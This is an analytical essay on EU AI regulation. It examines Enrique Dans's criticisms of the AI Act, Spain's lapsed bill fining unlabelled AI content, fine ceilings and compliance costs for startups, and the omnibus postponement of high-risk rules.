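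Preventive digital law was probably a minor cause of Europe's failure to produce large platforms, since most of that failure came before the strictest rules. It may matter more now, because the rules are stricter than they were in 2004 and European AI developers are mostly young companies, which such rules burden most. Nobody has yet measured the AI Act's effect on innovation, and much of the Act does not apply yet. The 20% data cost is real, but it is hard to see how it could explain a ninefold difference in investment.

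### "A platform, not a wall"

In June 2024 Dans saw almost no advantage in regulating AI, but his later writing comes closer to Bradford, though he does not cite her. In his October 2025 column on Apply AI, the billion-euro programme for sectors such as health, energy, manufacturing and farming, he wrote that regulation should build trust and guarantee quality without slowing adoption. Bradford reports a similar argument from the Commission, which expects companies that meet high standards to win customers who would otherwise distrust AI.

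Most of the obstacles he lists in October are not legal. He complains of too many local initiatives, disconnected programmes and funds lost in bureaucracy, and he asks for large cross-border projects instead of small pilots that nobody continues. He fears that a few big players will take most of the money, and that the companies it helps will end up under American ownership because Europe has too few investors to keep them.

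A billion euros is a modest sum, about a fiftieth of what private investors put into European AI between 2013 and 2024. It will go further if Europe aims to use AI rather than to build the largest models, as Dans recommends in his July 2026 post, *La oportunidad de Europa en inteligencia artificial no está donde todos están mirando*. He accepts that Europe is badly placed in the race for the largest models, which rewards capital and computing power. But he thinks a company gains little from a brilliant model without a system around it that records how the company works, who may do what and what happened last time.

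Dans writes that people currently build most of that system by hand. AI suppliers send engineers to each customer to map its processes, which he compares to consultancy with a model stuck on. Whoever turns this work into a standard product will win a second race, which rewards good governance, trust and knowledge of particular industries. He believes Europe is much better placed for that race than Europeans think.

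Draghi had made a similar recommendation in 2024, when he called the use of AI within European industry critical to higher productivity. He estimated that Europe hosted around 22% of the world's activity in autonomous robotics and 17% in AI services. In September 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, pointed to a 67% increase in the number of European companies adopting AI, PYMNTS reported. But much of that growth may have gone to American suppliers, who could also build the standard product Dans has in mind. A European competitor would still have to sell it in 27 countries and find the money to grow.

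### The three powers in late 2026

Dans's picture of the three powers is less accurate now than in March 2024. American federal policy still resembles it. In his first week back in office, President Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, according to The Regulatory Review. Several states, however, have adopted preventive rules for developers of the most advanced models. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). These laws are much narrower than the AI Act and do not cover uses such as hiring. China's government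 still controls who may enter the market, as Dans described, but it also imposes strict rules on the country's own AI developers, which Dans did not mention. The EU, by contrast, has postponed part of its Act. The three have drawn somewhat closer, although Euronews' *Leyes, promesas o férreo control* (2026) still described their approaches in October as very different.

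## Spain's fines for unlabelled AI content and the cost to small firms

The Spanish government drafted a law to fine companies that fail to label AI-generated content. In his column of 17 September 2025, Dans asked whether such fines would protect democracy or put a legal barrier in the way of innovation. The bill reached parliament in 2026 but lapsed that autumn, when the prime minister called an early election. The European labelling duties on which it was based apply even without the Spanish law.

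### The bill and the agency

Each member state has to set penalties for breaking the AI Act and name the authorities that supervise it. The Spanish bill would have done both. The government approved a first draft on 11 March 2025 (*El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley*, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025) and sent a final version to Congress on 26 May 2026. Congress published the text in June as *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, 2026) and gave members until the end of that month to propose amendments.

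On 5 October Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister, called a general election for 29 November. *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario* (Caballero, 2026) lists the regulation of AI among the unfinished laws that would lapse as a result. Only proposals from the regions and from citizens survived the dissolution of parliament, according to *Herencia para el nuevo Congreso* (Europa Press, 2026), so a new government that wants this law must introduce it again.

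The bill gave the central role to AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, based in A Coruña. AESIA would have policed labelling, received complaints from the public and coordinated the other supervisors. The data protection agency would have overseen biometric systems and border control, and the judiciary's governing council would have overseen AI used in the courts. The Bank of Spain would have covered finance, according to La Moncloa's *Council of Ministers* (2026). The bill did not cover general-purpose models because the European Commission supervises them.

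It is unclear whether AESIA can already fine anyone. In September 2026, El Plural wrote in *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* that the agency had held full power to do so since August 2025, when the Act's chapter on penalties began to apply. That is hard to reconcile with the bill's preamble, where the government argued that only a statute can define infringements, grade the penalties and decide who may impose them. If the government was right, no Spanish authority can punish Spanish companies for ignoring the labelling duties that now apply to them.

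### Dans's objections

Dans calls the law's aim praiseworthy on paper, given election campaigns full of hoaxes and increasingly sophisticated deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). But he doubts that fines will achieve it, and suspects that politicians wanted to look "tougher than anyone" on a problem that worries the average voter.

Dans's practical objection is that deepfakes cross borders, so an AESIA fine will have little effect on someone who spreads an election fake from a server abroad. Marks on AI content are also easy to erase or alter.

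Dans argues that labelling is harder for startups than for large platforms, which are used to dealing with different legal regimes and can build labelling systems that more or less work. A startup has to pay for labelling or detection tools, and it can't be sure what counts as AI-generated content or how to present it to the user. He also sees a contradiction in the government's policy, because it had approved about €150 million in subsidies for firms that develop or adopt AI while threatening the same firms with disproportionate penalties.

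Dans would fight disinformation with digital education, media literacy, platform transparency and international cooperation. He accepts that compulsory labels can be useful, but he doesn't want AESIA to become a "label police".

### Whether fines would stop deepfakes

On paper, the law applies more widely than Dans suggests. The Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU and, in some cases, foreign users whose output reaches Europeans. A large American company with European customers has good reason to comply, unlike an anonymous propagandist. The Act does not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

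The bill's procedure also supports Dans. AESIA would have had up to eighteen months to decide a case about a missing label, by which time the election would be long over. Before a case opened, the bill allowed emergency measures of up to three months, such as warning the public or taking a system out of use. These might have helped, but only against a known company.

Labels can also mislead if only honest people use them. A reader used to seeing AI images labelled may take an unlabelled fake for a real photograph. This risk supports Dans's case for media literacy, but it doesn't justify dropping labels, because learning to look for them is only useful if some content is labelled. Dans also lists platform transparency as an alternative to regulation, but the EU already requires it by law in the Digital Services Act.

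Dans contrasts Europe's preventive approach with the United States and Britain, where he says the debate is about self-regulation and open technical standards. The contrast was already incomplete when he wrote it, because California and China, which both have many AI companies, had adopted their own rules for marking AI content. A law California passed in 2024 requires the largest AI companies to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems generate. China's compulsory labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, about two weeks before his column.

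### What the law required and what it threatened

Article 50 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, already required labelling, although Dans presents the Spanish plan as a step beyond the Act. A company that makes an AI generator must mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. A company that uses the generator must tell the public when an image, recording or video is a deepfake, which the Act defines as content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and could pass as authentic. It must also disclose that AI wrote a text if it publishes the text to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

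The Spanish bill set penalties for breaching these duties but, as the government stated in the preamble, introduced no requirements for companies beyond the European ones. Spain could choose how to classify each breach, but it had to set penalties.

The duties are narrower than the phrase "unlabelled AI content" suggests. A bakery that writes its product descriptions with a chatbot does not have to label them, but an estate agent who uses AI to furnish photographs of an empty flat probably has to label the images, because a buyer could mistake them for unaltered photographs. Many small firms use AI in ways that fall between these two cases, so Dans's concern about legal uncertainty is reasonable.

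Dans overstates the fine, which he gives as up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. In the 2026 bill, that ceiling applied only to practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring. Failing to label was a "serious" infringement, with a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Dans was writing about the earlier draft, but Article 99 of the Act caps fines for breaking the transparency rules at €15 million or 3%, so €35 million would have been too high for a missing label in any draft.

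The maximum fine he cites now has some connection with deepfakes, because on 7 May 2026 the EU agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. According to La Moncloa, Spain requested the ban. It covers supplying or using such a system, whether or not the content is labelled.

### Fines that shrink with the firm

Each maximum fine is given as a sum in euros and a share of turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two, while under Article 99 small and medium-sized firms, including startups, face the lower.

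Under the Act, the maximum fine for failing to label a deepfake is €15 million or 3% of annual sales, whichever is lower for a startup and whichever is higher for a large company. A startup with €2 million in annual sales would therefore pay at most €60,000, while a company with €10 billion could pay up to €300 million.

| Ceiling | Startup, €2 million in sales | Company, €10 billion in sales |
|---|---|---|
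| Spanish bill for missing labels (€7.5 million or 1%) | €20,000 | €100 million |
| AI Act for transparency breaches (€15 million or 3%) | €60,000 | €300 million |
| Figure Dans gives (€35 million or 7%) | €140,000 | €700 million |

Even if Dans had been right about the ceiling, the startup would have risked €140,000, not tens of millions. These figures are maximums, and the bill required the authority to consider the firm's size, the harm done and how far the firm had cooperated. Still, €60,000 could wipe out a young company's profit for the year. Under the bill, the fine "may" be set at the lower figure, which is less firm than the Act's wording, but the bill also cited the Act's rule and made all penalties subject to it.

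The rule works badly for firms just above the size limit. A manufacturer with 300 employees and €60 million in sales is too big to be a medium-sized firm under EU law, so the higher figure applies. Under the Act, it could be fined up to €15 million for a missing label, a quarter of its annual sales. Such a firm would have been a stronger example for Dans than startups. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending several of the Act's concessions, including more lenient fines, to companies with fewer than 750 employees.

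### Costs that do not shrink

A fine tied to turnover is smaller for smaller firms, and a firm pays it only if it breaks the law. But every firm pays compliance costs, and a large part of them is the same however much the firm sells, because someone has to read the law, decide which rules apply and write the documents. A big company spreads that work over many products and customers, while a startup may have only one product. Dans's argument about startups depends much more on these fixed costs than on the fine, so the mistake about the fine barely weakens it.

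It is less clear how large the costs are. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that the provider of an average high-risk system, priced at about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or between 5% and 9% of the system's price in total. It estimated that a firm using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

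Those figures leave out the cost of setting up a quality management system, which the Act requires of high-risk providers. The study behind the Commission's impact assessment estimated this at €193,000 to €330,000 for a firm that had none. Even the lower figure is almost a tenth of annual sales for the startup in the example. All of these numbers are projections based on a draft that legislators later changed, not measurements of what firms have spent.

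Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) provide more recent evidence in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*. They held fifteen interviews in September and October 2025, most lasting 38 to 55 minutes, and a workshop with fifteen participants. They deliberately chose a wide range of organisations, from BMW and the software company SAP to small AI developers and civil society groups. The interviews can show how the Act causes difficulty, but not how many firms are affected, and they give no cost in euros. The companies also had an interest in asking for lighter rules.

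Small firms described the problem much as Dans does. The head of one health technology company said a startup making a high-risk device has to hire a regulatory officer "from day one", alongside its chief technology officer. A legal technology firm said every development step now needed an extra round of legal review. Some companies avoided high-risk products, and some reported that investors were hesitating. Customers were turning to large suppliers such as Microsoft and Adobe because they assumed big companies' products were more likely to comply. If that is common, the Act helps the companies whose dominance worries Dans.

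The interviews also contain much that doesn't fit his argument. Most of those interviewed welcomed the Act as a common European standard. Hacker and colleagues conclude that it is "not the main obstacle", and that companies struggle most with how it overlaps other EU laws. N26, a German online bank, estimated that the Act's conformity assessment repeated about 90% of what German banking rules already demanded. Letting one assessment count for both would cut costs without removing any protection.

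Some small firms would benefit from more regulation of larger ones. A company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's general-purpose model needs to know how the developer trained that model. The Act requires most model developers to supply some information, but Hacker and colleagues argue that it does not make them cooperate closely enough. Firms using open-source models said they had no real insight into how those models were trained.

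Maria Zerhusen of the recruitment technology company Empion said that companies that take the Act seriously spend heavily on understanding it, while others ignore it because no authority is enforcing it yet. The Spanish bill would have provided that enforcement. Its failure spares small firms the fines, but it also leaves those that take the Act seriously competing with firms that have spent nothing on it.

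Almost all of this evidence concerns high-risk systems, but Dans was writing about labels. For a firm that only uses an AI generator, labelling may only mean adding a line of text under a picture. A firm that makes a generator has a harder technical task. It can use free standards such as C2PA, which attaches a signed record of a file's origin, but a screenshot of the file won't include that record. There seems to be no good estimate of what labelling costs a small company, but it is probably much less than the cost of complying with the rules for a high-risk system.

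### Help for small firms

The Act contains several concessions to small firms that Dans does not mention in the column. They can use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Outside certifiers must take a firm's size into account when setting fees, and the smallest companies may run a simpler quality management system. These measures directly reduce the fixed costs, unlike the lower ceiling on fines.

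The Act also requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test their systems under supervision before selling them, and the regulator explains what the law requires. Small firms have priority and normally pay nothing. If a participant follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaching the Act during the test. Sandboxes address the complaint about legal uncertainty better than the other concessions do, but only for firms that get a place.

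Spain created a sandbox by decree in November 2023, before the Act was final, and the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) called the experience satisfactory. The bill would have replaced that decree and put AESIA in charge of the permanent scheme. Dans portrays the government as giving money while threatening fines, but the bill that contained the fines also had rules for helping firms avoid them.

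Dans could also have fairly complained that the bill would have fined companies for breaking the rules, but given public bodies only a warning and an order to put things right for the same breach. The AI Act permits this difference, but it is awkward for a government that wants citizens to trust what they see and read.

### What the AI omnibus postponed

The labelling duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* (de la Serna, 2026), although the Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market some extra months. The high-risk rules were due on the same day, but the AI omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them, in some cases until 2028 (El Español, 2026).

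The Commission's proposal set December 2027 as the latest start date for the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for those on AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. The Commission chose later dates because the technical standards were late. These standards turn a general duty, such as keeping a system accurate, into tests an engineer can carry out. Without them, a company could spend money on compliance and later find it had done the wrong thing.

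The delay can be read as a concession to critics like Dans. The Commission says it reduces the burden on companies and avoids legal uncertainty while the standards are being written. Companies interviewed by Hacker and colleagues had asked for more time, and one European AI company said the deadline should have been two years later. The delay also lends some support to Dans's warning about strict early rules, since the EU had to amend the Act before much of it applied. But the rules had arrived before the guidance companies needed to follow them, rather than becoming outdated in the way he predicted.

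Consumer and civil rights groups see a loss of protection. De la Serna points out that Europeans now have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine, but must wait for controls on systems that influence whether they get a job, a loan, a public benefit or a residence permit. Anabel Arias of CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, said people should lower their expectations of the Act, which she regards as regulating technology rather than protecting rights as the GDPR does. Civil society groups had told Hacker and colleagues that extending the deadlines could lead to reopening the whole Act. The delay is also unfair to firms that prepared for August 2026, because they paid early for compliance that their competitors can now put off.

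Dans wrote the last of his autumn 2025 columns on AI regulation a month before the omnibus, so they do not assess it. His September argument could be used to defend or criticize the delay in the omnibus. He wanted rules flexible enough for small firms to grow, and a delay gives them time. But he also complained that startups did not know what the law would require of them, and a company planning a hiring tool has now had to plan for two different dates.
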